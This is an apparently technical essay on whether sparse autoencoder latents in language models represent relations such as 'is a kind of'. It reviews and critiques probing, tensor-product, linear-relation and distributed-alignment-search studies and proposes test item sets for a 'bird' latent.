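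### Pairs, order and new words

Unlike a category latent, which can respond to a single word, a relation latent can fire only where information about both related words is available. Models such as Gemma and Llama process text from left to right, so in "a robin is a bird" the activation at "robin" cannot depend on the later word "bird". Researchers therefore have to look for relation latents at "bird" or later tokens, where attention, which moves information between tokens, may have combined information about the two words.

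Having both words in one activation is still not enough. Suppose each word adds its own amount to the latent's encoder sum, so that the pair $(A, B)$ gives $s(A) + t(B)$. Then

$$\big[s(\text{robin}) + t(\text{bird})\big] + \big[s(\text{hammer}) + t(\text{tool})\big] = \big[s(\text{robin}) + t(\text{tool})\big] + \big[s(\text{hammer}) + t(\text{bird})\big].$$

A relation latent should have a positive sum for both pairs on the left and a sum of zero or less for both pairs on the right. This is impossible because the two sides are equal. If a latent passes this crossing test, the model must therefore have compared the two words by the layer where the SAE reads the activation.

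The latent must also depend on word order, because reversing "a robin is a bird" makes it false as a general statement. A latent that fires equally on both orders detects at most that the words are related. Finally, the latent must work on new words. If researchers choose it using birds and tools, they should test it on other categories, such as furniture and diseases. A latent that fires on "a robin is a bird" and "a gull is a bird" but never on "a hammer is a tool" is better described as a "bird" latent that is sensitive to the sentence's wording.

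### Which word is the robin and which is the bird

Word order is a problem for the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of concept directions. If "robin" is $(1, 0)$ and "bird" is $(0, 1)$, their sum is $(1, 1)$ in either order, so we can't tell from it which word has the narrower meaning.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models solve this with tensor product representations, an idea that Paul Smolensky developed in the 1980s. Each word, called a filler, is combined with a role, such as subject or object. Fillers and roles both have vectors, and multiplying a filler $f_i$ by its role $r_i$ gives a grid of numbers. The representation is the sum of these grids:

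$$E = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$$

In the example, let the role "narrower term" be $(1, 0)$ and the role "broader term" be $(1, 1)$. The two word orders now give different results:

$$\text{robin is a bird: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{bird is a robin: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the grid by a role's unbinding vector gives the word in that role. The unbinding vector has a dot product of 1 with that role's vector and 0 with the others. For "narrower term" it is $(1, -1)$, which turns the first grid into $(1, 0)$, or "robin", and the second into $(0, 1)$, or "bird". A linear map turns the grid into an ordinary activation.

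Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted filler and role vectors to the activations of three language models at the final full stop. On new sentences, the fitted representation explained 64 to 74 percent of the variance in the language models and at least 90 percent in three models designed to produce sentence embeddings.

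They then built SAEs from the fitted vectors without the usual training. Each latent stood for one word in one role, such as "actor as subject", and its encoder came from the unbinding vector. To score a latent, they calculated how often it had a higher value on a sentence with its word in the right role than on a sentence without it, where 50 percent is chance. The constructed latents scored 95 to almost 100 percent across the six models. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored 94 to 98 percent on the language models and 73 to 93 percent on the embedding models. Trained latents can therefore depend on a word's role as well as the word itself, at least in sentences that all have the same structure.

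The role also affects the models' output. Zhang and McCoy changed the subject of a sentence inside the model by adding the difference that their account predicts. The effects on the next word matched those of swapping in a real activation almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

But none of these latents represents a relation. "Actor as subject" and "actor as object" are two separate latents, and the dictionary doesn't link them. For "is a kind of", the equivalent would be latents such as "robin as the narrower term" and "bird as the broader term". The grid also adds together each role's contribution, so any single latent that reads it computes a sum of the form $s(A) + t(B)$ and fails the crossing test. Roles preserve the order of the terms in a claim such as "robins are birds", but the model needs a further step to represent whether the claim is true.

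### A relation as a map from one word to another

A model might not need a unit for the relation at all. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, described relations as transformations instead. For "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", they approximated everything the model does between the activation $s$ of the subject and the final activation $o$ that produces the answer by

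$$o \approx \beta W s + b,$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ belong to the relation and are the same for every subject. They did not train $W$. They measured how small changes in the subject's activation change the output, averaged the result over eight examples, and then scaled it up by a constant $\beta$ because the average underestimated the size of the changes.

In an invented example for "is a kind of", the first coordinate represents "bird", the second "tool", and the third whatever distinguishes one member of a category from another. "Robin" is $(1, 0, 0.5)$ and "hammer" is $(0, 1, -0.3)$. A matrix that keeps the first two coordinates and erases the third turns "robin" into "bird" and "hammer" into "tool". Adding a fixed vector could not do this, because the two words need different vectors: $(0, 0, -0.5)$ for "robin" and $(0, 0, 0.3)$ for "hammer".

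The difference matters for SAEs because a latent's decoder can only add one fixed direction, in varying amounts. Hernandez and colleagues tested the fixed-vector version, $o \approx s + b$, and it predicted the model's answers less well than the full map for every type of relation. A relation latent is therefore unlikely to turn "robin" into "bird" just by adding its direction to the activation. It could still act as a switch that selects which map later layers apply.

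The full map worked for only some relations. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In 48 percent of them, they found a map that gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched the model on more than 6 percent of companies, although GPT-J could name 69 of the executives. One of the 47 relations, "object superclass", is a subclass relation with 76 pairs, and GPT-J completed about 53 of them correctly.

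Later work suggests that such maps may not encode relations either. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with an accuracy of around 0.65 in any combination. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the map fitted to characteristics. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, that a subject's activation already contains. In the toy example, the matrix also reads off a category that is already part of "robin", so it would work just as well for the question "What group does a robin belong to?"

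Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They scored what a model is likely to output about a subject after the neutral phrase "is known for". Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how well the relation's linear map worked, although it used no information about the relation. All 28 relations concern named things such as people and countries, so the result may not hold for ordinary kinds of things such as robins and hammers. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found that a linear read-out of a sentence's tense worked much better in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B, so a relation may look linear in one model but not in another. Their results also varied with the layer and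 the wording of the question.

Relational maps can also produce directions of the kind an SAE might learn. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) ran the map backwards, from the answer to the subject. This gives a direction for a relation paired with one answer, such as "located in country: France", which should be present in "Paris" but not in "Berlin". In Llama 2 7B, classifying with these directions gave the right answer 81 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for an ordinary linear classifier. Subtracting one direction and adding another made the new answer more likely than the old one in 78 percent of cases.

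Applying the same procedure to "is a kind of" with "bird" as the second term would give a direction shared by robins, gulls and penguins. This is a category direction, because fixing the second term reduces the two-place relation to a one-place predicate, "is a bird". If models handle the relation this way, an SAE could have a latent for each category, and the relation would exist only in the weights that use those latents.

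### A search for relation latents using WordNet

Diera and Scherp looked for the relation in the latents. They took 1,000 pairs each of hypernyms, hyponyms, synonyms and antonyms from WordNet and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They kept only lower-case words, which excludes names such as Paris, so the study covers subclasses but not instances. About two thirds of the words were nouns, and no word appeared in both the training and the test set.

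Diera and Scherp put each pair into three neutral sentences: "The word A relates to B", "A and B are connected" and "Consider A and B together". None of these mentions a kind or a category, so the wording did not specifically prompt the model to work out which word was broader. They then averaged the activations over all tokens in each sentence. Averaging ignores position, so information about word order survives only if the individual activations already encode it.

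A probe had to assign each average to one of the five classes, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The researchers tested three models of increasing size: Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose with model size, and hyponymy was easier to identify than hypernymy in all three.

For the SAE experiments, they ranked the latents by the size of their weights in a probe and, in Llama, selected the top 256 of 32,768 for each relation. In the injection test, they inserted a relation's latents into unrelated pairs and counted how many more pairs the probe assigned to that relation. In the ablation test, they set the latents to zero on pairs that had the relation and counted how many the probe no longer classified correctly. They also measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the relation minus its highest score for any of the other three. The table gives the results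 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Hypernymy | Hyponymy | Antonymy | Synonymy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak accuracy of the probe on activations | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Injection: net share of pairs that switch to the relation | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Injection: standardised change in margin | 3.07 | 2.97 | 1.88 | 2.14 |
| Ablation: share of pairs that leave the class | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
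| Ablation: standardised change in margin | −0.18 | −0.94 | −0.49 | −0.35 |

The effects were much weaker in the smaller models, where injection never switched more than 25 percent of pairs. As a control, Diera and Scherp repeated the interventions with equally large sets of random latents, and the effects were less than a tenth as large.

The effect of injection also depends on the wording. In Llama, injection switched 72 percent of pairs on average with the original sentences, 70 percent with the two words alone, and 48 percent with the unseen sentence "A occurs with B". The latents therefore carry over to new words and partly to new wording, which memorised pairs alone would not explain.

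The random latents are a weaker control than they seem, because a large difference between them and the selected latents was almost guaranteed. In a linear probe, setting a latent to zero changes the score in proportion to the latent's value multiplied by its weight. The researchers had picked latents with large weights, while random latents mostly have small weights and are often inactive. A stricter control would use latents that fire as often and as strongly as the selected ones.

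All the effects are also effects on a probe. Diera and Scherp acknowledge this limit and make no claim about the words the model produces. The results in the table would be the same even if Llama used none of the 256 latents to complete "A robin is a kind of".

### Is hypernymy redundant and hyponymy compact?

Diera and Scherp attribute the ablation results to a difference in how the model stores the two relations. In their view, hypernymy is spread redundantly over many latents, so removing 256 of them does little damage, while hyponymy depends on a small set.

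The shares of pairs that left the class, 0.35 for hypernymy and 0.41 for hyponymy, give little support to this. There were about 200 test pairs per relation. If the three sentences for a pair tend to change together, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, almost as large as the difference. Also, a pair can leave the correct class only if the probe first put it there, which happened more often for hyponymy. Dividing each share by the peak accuracy in the table gives 0.47 for hypernymy and 0.49 for hyponymy. This correction is rough because those accuracies come from a probe on ordinary activations, but it removes most of the difference.

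The margins differ much more, by a factor of five. Redundancy could cause this, but so could the way the latents were selected. Diera and Scherp ranked them by the absolute size of their weights, so the 256 latents for hypernymy can include some that lower its score. Suppose one latent adds 2.0 to the hypernymy score of a pair and another subtracts 1.8. Removing both lowers the score by only 0.2, even though the first supplied all the positive evidence. The margin would also stay the same if ablation lowered the score of the highest-scoring alternative by an equal amount.

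The two measures together are a reason to take this possibility seriously. For hypernymy, about a third of all pairs left the class even though the average margin hardly changed. Either many pairs were close to the boundary, or some lost a lot of support while others gained it.

The experiment does not measure compactness directly, because it removed 256 latents for each relation. To measure it, one could plot the accuracy of a k-sparse probe against $k$ for each relation. If hyponymy is compact, its curve should level off at a smaller $k$. To test for redundancy, one could remove the top latents and train a new probe on the rest. If the new probe recognises hypernymy almost as well as the old one, the remaining latents contain the same information.

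Even a compact set of 256 latents would be far from one feature for the relation. The set could be a single relation feature that has split, or a collection of latents for abstract nouns, technical terms and common topics that happen to help the probe. The easiest way to tell would be to look at what the individual latents fire on, which Diera and Scherp do not describe.

### What happens when the words change places

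To test the effect of word order, Diera and Scherp swapped the two words in each sentence and switched the correct label between hypernymy and hyponymy. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for the hypernym pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 for the hyponym pairs. Unrelated pairs stayed at 0.91. They conclude that hypernymy is stable under reversal and hyponymy is fragile, which matches their account of the ablations.

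But reversing a hyponym pair makes hypernymy the correct answer. Grouping the same four numbers by correct answer leads to a different conclusion.

| Correct answer | Pairs collected for that relation | Pairs reversed from the other relation |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Hyponymy | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The probe detects hyponymy fairly well in both sets of pairs, but it detects hypernymy well only in the pairs collected as examples of it. On this reading, only its detection of hypernymy fails to generalise. One possible reason is that the two sets contain different sorts of words. A broad word has many narrower words below it in WordNet, whereas a narrow word has only a few broader words above it, so the sampling method can easily produce one set with more obscure words than the other.

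It is also unclear which order the paper counts as hypernymy. Its list of examples gives "dog → animal", with the broader word second, but its description of the reversal test gives "The word animal relates to dog", with the broader word first. Either way, the probe evidently distinguishes the two orders to some extent, since it gave the reversed label to at least 65 percent of the reversed pairs. But any claim that one direction is redundant and the other compact depends on knowing which order each label refers to.

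### A relation, or how general each word is

Word order and new words don't rule out a simpler explanation. Suppose part of every word's activation represents how general the word is, written $g$. A probe could then score a pair by

$$g(B) - g(A).$$

The score is positive for "robin" and "bird" and negative when the words are reversed, so the probe is sensitive to word order. It also works for new words as long as the model represents their generality in the same way. But it would accept "robin" and "furniture" as readily as "robin" and "bird". The score has the form $s(A) + t(B)$, so it must fail the crossing test.

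Classifiers for word relations have taken a similar shortcut before, known as lexical memorisation. A classifier learns that "animal" is usually the broader word in its training pairs, then answers "hypernym" whenever "animal" appears, whatever the other word is. Diera and Scherp cite 2023 work by Roussinov and colleagues that attributes much of the apparent success of language models on relation benchmarks to this effect. Diera and Scherp kept training and test words separate so that the probe couldn't rely on memorising "animal" itself, but it could still learn what broad words have in common.

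The unrelated pairs partly test whether a probe detects more than generality. Some of them must combine a narrow word with a broad one, and a probe that used only generality would often mistake these for hypernyms or hyponyms. Llama's probe recognised up to 93 percent of unrelated pairs, so it probably also detects whether two words are related. However, the unrelated pairs were drawn separately and contain different words from the related ones, so the probe might recognise some of them from the words alone. Making unrelated pairs by recombining the words in the hypernym pairs would prevent this, because "robin" and "tool" would appear as often in unrelated pairs as in related ones.

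A probe that combines relatedness with generality would still not detect the relation "is a kind of". "Wheel" and "vehicle" are related, and "vehicle" is arguably the more general word, but a wheel is a part of a vehicle rather than a kind of vehicle.

### Operations in circuits

Better evidence for relation-like features comes from circuit tracing, in which researchers follow how features at different layers lead to a particular answer. The features usually come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. Researchers at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

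*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of that work, describes two examples. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model inferred internally that Dallas is in Texas, then combined a feature for "Texas" with one that the researchers labelled "say a capital" to reach "Austin". For the prompt "the opposite of small is", the researchers replaced the values that represented "antonym" with values that represented "synonym", and the answer changed from "large" to "little".

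In the antonym example, the intervention changed the model's answer, a requirement that the WordNet study did not meet. The model still gave an answer about size, so the example also separates the relation from the word it applies to.

Still, the feature is active because the prompt requires an opposite. It represents an operation the model performs on one word, and such a latent need not fire when "small" and "large" merely appear together in a text. The "say a capital" feature is even harder to classify, because it could represent either the relation between a state and its capital or just the category the answer should belong to. A feature labelled "say a type of animal" would be ambiguous in the same way for the prompt "A robin is a kind of".

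A swap like the one for antonyms could test whether a model has latents for the relation "is a kind of". After "A bird is a kind of", a model should answer "animal", and after "One kind of bird is the", it should name a bird such as "robin". Researchers could find latents that are active on the first wording for many different nouns, replace them with the latents active on the second, and check whether the model names a narrower category instead of a broader one. If latents found with animals and plants had the same effect on tools and furniture, they would represent the relation's direction, up or down the hierarchy, for more than the words used to find them.

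Some relations may have no latent because the model stores them in its weights. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports attention heads that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south". Attention heads are components that copy and transform information from other tokens. The post identifies the antonym heads by analysing their weight matrices in models of several sizes and designs. Their transformation resembles the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues, but it is part of the model rather than an approximation of many layers. An SAE trained on activations could reconstruct both the "hot" going into such a head and the "cold" coming out without a latent for opposites.

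Attention also lets a model compare two words. An attention head calculates a score, $a^\top M b$, that determines how much one token draws on another, where $a$ and $b$ are the two tokens' activations and $M$ is a matrix of weights. The score multiplies the words' contributions instead of adding them, so it can pass the crossing test. For example, let "robin" and "bird" both be $(1, 0)$ in the space where the head compares them, and "hammer" and "tool" both be $(0, 1)$. If $M$ leaves vectors unchanged, the score is 1 for the two true pairs and 0 for the two crossed ones. With a different $M$, the score can also depend on which word comes first.

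Researchers have begun to break these scores into interpretable parts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies small subspaces in which matching features produce high attention, including some for semantic categories and binding. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues explain attention as interactions between pairs of features and add the results to their circuit diagrams. The multitoken transcoder, described in Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, the Transformer Circuits Thread, reads the whole context and gives each latent its own mixture of the model's attention patterns.

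A latent of this last kind can depend on two tokens at once, while an ordinary SAE latent can do so only after the model has combined them. It is therefore a more natural candidate for the "is a kind of" relation, and the recombined WordNet pairs would be a good first test.

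## Telling category membership apart from similarity in a test

A latent that fires on robins, gulls and bats could be a faulty "bird" latent or a good latent for flying animals. If it is faulty, the SAE may be the cause, since absorption and hedging both blur concepts that the model represents separately. Another possible cause is that the model itself represents a bat as something like a bird.

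A probe on the raw activations helps to separate these cases. If the probe distinguishes birds from bats and no latent does, the SAE has lost the distinction. This loss can be considerable even in ideal conditions, such as the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature is given its own direction. Probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

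A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't distinguish category membership from similarity when it reasons. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) studied how language models reason more directly in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*.

### Property inheritance in four models

If birds have the T9 hormone, then robins have it too. Psychologists call this inference property inheritance. One explanation is that people store a taxonomy and pass properties down it, but Sloman suggested that they might be judging similarity instead. He found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

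Rodriguez and colleagues gave this kind of problem to four chat models. In each prompt, they stated that one category is "daxable" and asked for a Yes or No answer on whether another is too. Because the property is invented, the model can't rely on facts it already knows. The categories came from THINGS, a database of everyday objects, and formed 2,016 pairs of a broad category and one of its members, such as toy and doll. For each broad category, the researchers added as many non-members as members, half very similar to the category and half very dissimilar.

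The test uses two measures of similarity. Word-sense similarity compares vectors built from the contexts in which a word appears with a particular meaning. SPoSE similarity comes from experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the vector for a category is the average of its members' vectors. By the SPoSE measure, "bee" has a similarity of 0.92 to "bird" and "penguin" has 0.82, so a model that relied on similarity would wrongly rank "bee" above "penguin" as a bird.

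The table gives the share of pairs on which each model preferred the right answer (guessing would score 0.50) and the rank correlation between similarity and the probability of Yes. The two sets of pairs differ because the non-members were chosen separately using each measure.

| Model | Correct, word-sense set | Correct, SPoSE set | Correlation, word-sense | Correlation, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
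| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The models also preferred No in 83 to 98 percent of cases where the premise and question concerned different properties, so they were not just reacting to the two nouns.

The correlations overstate the role of similarity, because members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are. Even a model that used only the taxonomy would show a positive correlation. Analysing members and non-members separately avoids this problem. In both groups, the average probability of Yes was higher for the more similar items. But it was mostly above one half for members, including the dissimilar ones, and rarely above it for non-members, so membership largely determined the answer.

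### Distributed alignment search

Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to test whether the two influences share a representation. DAS starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate step, here that the model works out whether B is a kind of A before it answers. It then looks for the part of the activation that encodes the result of that step.

DAS uses pairs of prompts. The base prompt might ask about birds and orchids, where the answer is No, and the source prompt about birds and robins, where it is Yes. The method rotates both activations, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base, and rotates back:

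$$h' = R^\top\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here $R$ is the rotation and $m$ marks the coordinates to copy. Training adjusts both until the model's answer to the question about orchids changes to Yes, as the hypothesis predicts.

The rotation is necessary because the information may be spread across several neurons. Suppose a model stores the verdict in the sum of two neurons and something unrelated in their difference. The base is $(1, -1)$, with a sum of 0 and a difference of 2, and the source is $(2, 2)$, with a sum of 4 and a difference of 0. Copying only the sum from the source into the base gives $(3, 1)$, which has the source's sum and keeps the base's difference. Copying the first neuron instead gives $(2, -1)$, which has a sum of 1 and a difference of 3, so it fails to transfer the verdict and also changes the unrelated information.

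The researchers trained DAS on 3,000 prompts and tested it on the rest. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the altered model gives the predicted answer. This accuracy was high at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. It was low at the first noun, where the model has not yet processed the second.

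A method as flexible as DAS could also create an effect that the model does not normally have. To test for this, the researchers replaced Yes and No with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" and trained DAS again. The scores were always lower with these words, so DAS was not simply learning an arbitrary link between activations and words.

### How much of the subspace is similarity

Rodriguez and colleagues trained DAS only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so that taxonomy and similarity predicted the same answers. They then tested it on dissimilar members and similar non-members, where the two predict different answers. Accuracy fell substantially in every model, so the search had relied on similarity when the training data allowed it. A latent chosen because it fires on robins but not on hammers could likewise be tracking similarity instead of category membership.

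In another experiment, they trained DAS on a balanced mixture, which only the taxonomy could fit. They tested it on a similar mixture and on the conflicting pairs.

| Model | Word-sense: balanced | Word-sense: conflicting | SPoSE: balanced | SPoSE: conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
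| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

They conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models, but the results support a milder claim. The drop is only 3 to 5 points with word-sense similarity and 17 to 18 points with SPoSE, so the amount of mixing depends heavily on what counts as similar. A subspace that carried only similarity would also get most of the conflicting pairs wrong, whereas the scores are 0.63 and above, so taxonomy still has more influence.

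The models' mistakes could explain part of the drop. On the balanced SPoSE pairs, the DAS scores are almost the same as the models' accuracy without any intervention. Conflicting pairs are harder for the models, so even a subspace that perfectly carried a model's own verdict would score lower on them. In that case, similarity would have influenced the verdict earlier in the computation, rather than being a separate variable in the same subspace. Testing only pairs the models answer correctly would help decide between these explanations.

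A more general objection is that an intervention of this kind can open a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose neuron $x$ tracks membership but the model does not use it, while neuron $y$ affects the answer but is always zero. The base is $(0, 0)$ and the source is $(1, 0)$. Copying the source's component along the diagonal into the base changes the base to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so $y$ becomes active and the answer changes. The control with "chart" and "view" does not rule this out.

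The closest follow-up is the study of invented taxonomies by Sobotka and colleagues. In a further experiment, they trained two one-billion-parameter models on the shared properties alone, then gave one entity a new property in the prompt. After a few examples, the models extended the property to that entity's nearest sibling more than to other entities. When the prompt implied a different grouping from the one in training, the models followed the prompt. But entities in the same category also shared more properties, so the experiment does not separate taxonomy from similarity. Adding an entity that belongs to one branch but has most of the properties of another, like an invented penguin, would separate the two.

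### An item set for a "bird" latent

A test of a supposed "bird" latent needs items that separate being a bird from resembling one or being associated with birds. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise consider difficult negative examples and attempts to find counterexamples stronger evidence for a latent's label than a list of texts on which it fires.

Penguins and ostriches are birds but not typical ones. Bats and bees resemble birds in some respects but are not birds. "Nest" and "feather" are associated with birds without naming animals at all. Invented words can separate the three explanations further, because the experimenter controls everything the model knows about them:

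- "The dax is a bird, although it burrows and cannot fly."
- "The dax is not a bird, although it flies, sings and builds nests."

Both sentences contain "bird", so a latent that responds only to the topic should respond similarly to both. The experimenter would measure the latent's activation at the second "dax", in a following sentence such as "I saw the dax", because the first "dax" comes before its description. Each invented word should appear in both sentences, so that its spelling can't affect the result.

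The counts below are made up. They show what three different latents might do on 200 items, of which 80 are birds.

| Items | Number | Membership latent | Similarity latent | Association latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical birds (robin) | 40 | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Atypical birds (penguin) | 20 | 18 | 7 | 17 |
| Invented words introduced as birds | 20 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| Similar non-birds (bat) | 40 | 3 | 27 | 8 |
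| Associated words (nest) | 40 | 2 | 3 | 33 |
| Invented words introduced as non-birds | 20 | 3 | 14 | 16 |
| Unrelated words (hammer) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Recall** | | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| **Precision** | | 90% | 53% | 55% |

The membership latent fires on 72 of the 80 birds and on 8 other items, so its recall and precision are both 90 percent. The association latent has the same recall, and only its low precision distinguishes it from the membership latent. If the test had included only typical birds and unrelated words, all three latents would have had recall of at least 95 percent and precision of at least 97 percent.

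The individual rows are more informative than the totals, since precision changes with the number of items in each group. Twenty unrelated words are too few to rule out a latent that fires on many kinds of text. If a latent fired on 5 percent of all words at random, it would fire on none of the 20 about 36 percent of the time. The experimenter should also measure how often the latent fires on a large sample of ordinary text.

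"Bat", "crane" and "kite" have other meanings, so the sentence has to make clear which one applies. Every group of birds should include both common and rare ones, because SAEs often lack latents for rare concepts. Adding translations can help show whether a latent represents the category or only English words. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not fire on its French translation.

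A latent can also encode category membership while having higher values for more typical members. If its values are around 4 for robins, 2 for penguins and 0.5 for bats, a threshold of 1 separates the birds from the bats. No threshold can separate them if bats have higher values than penguins. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses human ratings of how typical each item is, which would be more precise than dividing birds into typical and atypical ones. But it compares words by the overlap between their sets of active latents, so it measures similarity between whole representations rather than whether a single latent encodes membership.

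### Counting several latents together

Splitting and absorption can make a real category fail a test that uses only one latent. Suppose the main "bird" latent doesn't fire on some species that have their own latents. The experimenter adds "penguin", "robin" and "seabird" latents, and counts an item as detected if any of the four latents fires.

| Items | Number | Main latent | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
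| Typical birds | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| Atypical birds | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Invented words introduced as birds | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Similar non-birds | 40 | 3 | 5 |
| Associated words | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Invented words introduced as non-birds | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Unrelated words | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Recall** | | 68% | 90% |
| **Precision** | | 89% | 84% |
| **F1** | | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The main latent detects 75 percent of typical birds but only 40 percent of atypical ones. Absorption or splitting explains this gap better than similarity does, because the latent hardly fires on bats and detects most of the invented birds that burrow and cannot fly.

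To count as absorption, the "penguin" latent should also contain the "bird" direction that a probe finds. Otherwise the set of latents may just be a list of species. Sixty perfect latents for the 60 real birds would have a recall of 75 percent, a precision of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.86, well above the main latent's score, even if the dictionary contained nothing for birds in general. These latents would not fire on any invented bird, so the invented words are the most important part of this test.

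*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested image SAEs on photographs of birds. Groups of latents matched labelled attributes, such as the colour of a bird's underparts, better than single latents did, but adding candidate latents also increased accidental matches. An experimenter should therefore choose the set of latents on some birds and test it on others, then compare it with equally large random sets of latents that fire about as often.

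### Subclasses and individuals

A test of the claim that birds are a subclass of animals should include parts and related things among its similar non-members. For vehicles, "headlight" is a good choice. A headlight is not a vehicle, but its word-sense similarity to "vehicle" is 0.82 in the data of Rodriguez and colleagues, compared with 0.70 for "sled", which is a vehicle.

Reversing the pair is a stronger test, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. When Rodriguez and colleagues swapped the nouns in true pairs, the models switched from Yes to No only 24 to 49 percent of the time. A Yes to the swapped question may still be reasonable, because if robins have a new hormone, one might guess that other birds do too. Asking directly whether every bird is a robin would avoid this ambiguity. The wording also matters, since a different prompt raised the switch rate for Gemma 2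 2B from 24 to 55 percent.

The subspaces DAS found gave a clearer result in the largest model. The researchers took cases in which the intervention had changed No to Yes, then reversed the nouns. At the last token of the second noun, the same intervention produced Yes in only 7 to 8 percent of cases in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 71 to 77 percent in Gemma 2 2B. Similarity alone can't explain the 9B result, so that model's subspace must carry some information about direction.

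Another useful check is to skip a level of the taxonomy. Since the subclass relation is transitive, "robin" should fall under "animal" as well as "bird", although robins are less similar to the average animal than to the average bird. If the "animal" latent activates on "bird" but not on "robin", absorption needs to be ruled out before concluding that the model lacks the relation. In the property-inheritance task, a model that used only the taxonomy would extend a property from animals to robins as readily as from birds to robins.

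Testing whether a latent represents the instance relation requires pairs of sentences that differ in little besides that relation. "Dax is a bird" introduces an individual, while "A dax is a bird" introduces a kind, using the same invented word and the same class. A latent for the instance relation should fire after the first sentence but not the second. It should also not fire after "Dax saw a bird", or it may only be detecting names. One could also check whether the model rates "two daxes" as acceptable after the second sentence, and whether it wrongly answers that Fido is a species when given "Fido is a dog" and "the dog is a species".

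### Several dictionaries, and effects on the answer

A latent from one dictionary could be an accident of training, so the test should cover several random seeds, dictionary sizes and values of L0. In Chanin's comparison of four similar Matryoshka designs, each trained with three seeds, a different design scored best for each seed on several common measures.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that finding the same latent repeatedly does not confirm its meaning. They cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs for models with random weights had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models in several settings. The experimenter could also run the bird test on a randomised model. A latent might still fire on the word "robin", but it should not distinguish invented words for birds from other invented words.

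Ablating and steering the latent then show whether it affects the model's output. As in the first-letter ablations, the experimenter should leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

The inputs that activate a latent may differ from the outputs it promotes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each latent's encoder with the vectors for input words and its decoder with the vectors for output words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the encoders of latents in early layers often matched a coherent group of input words, while the decoders of latents in late layers often matched a group of output words. A latent could therefore fire on all birds but mainly promote words such as "nest" and "feather".

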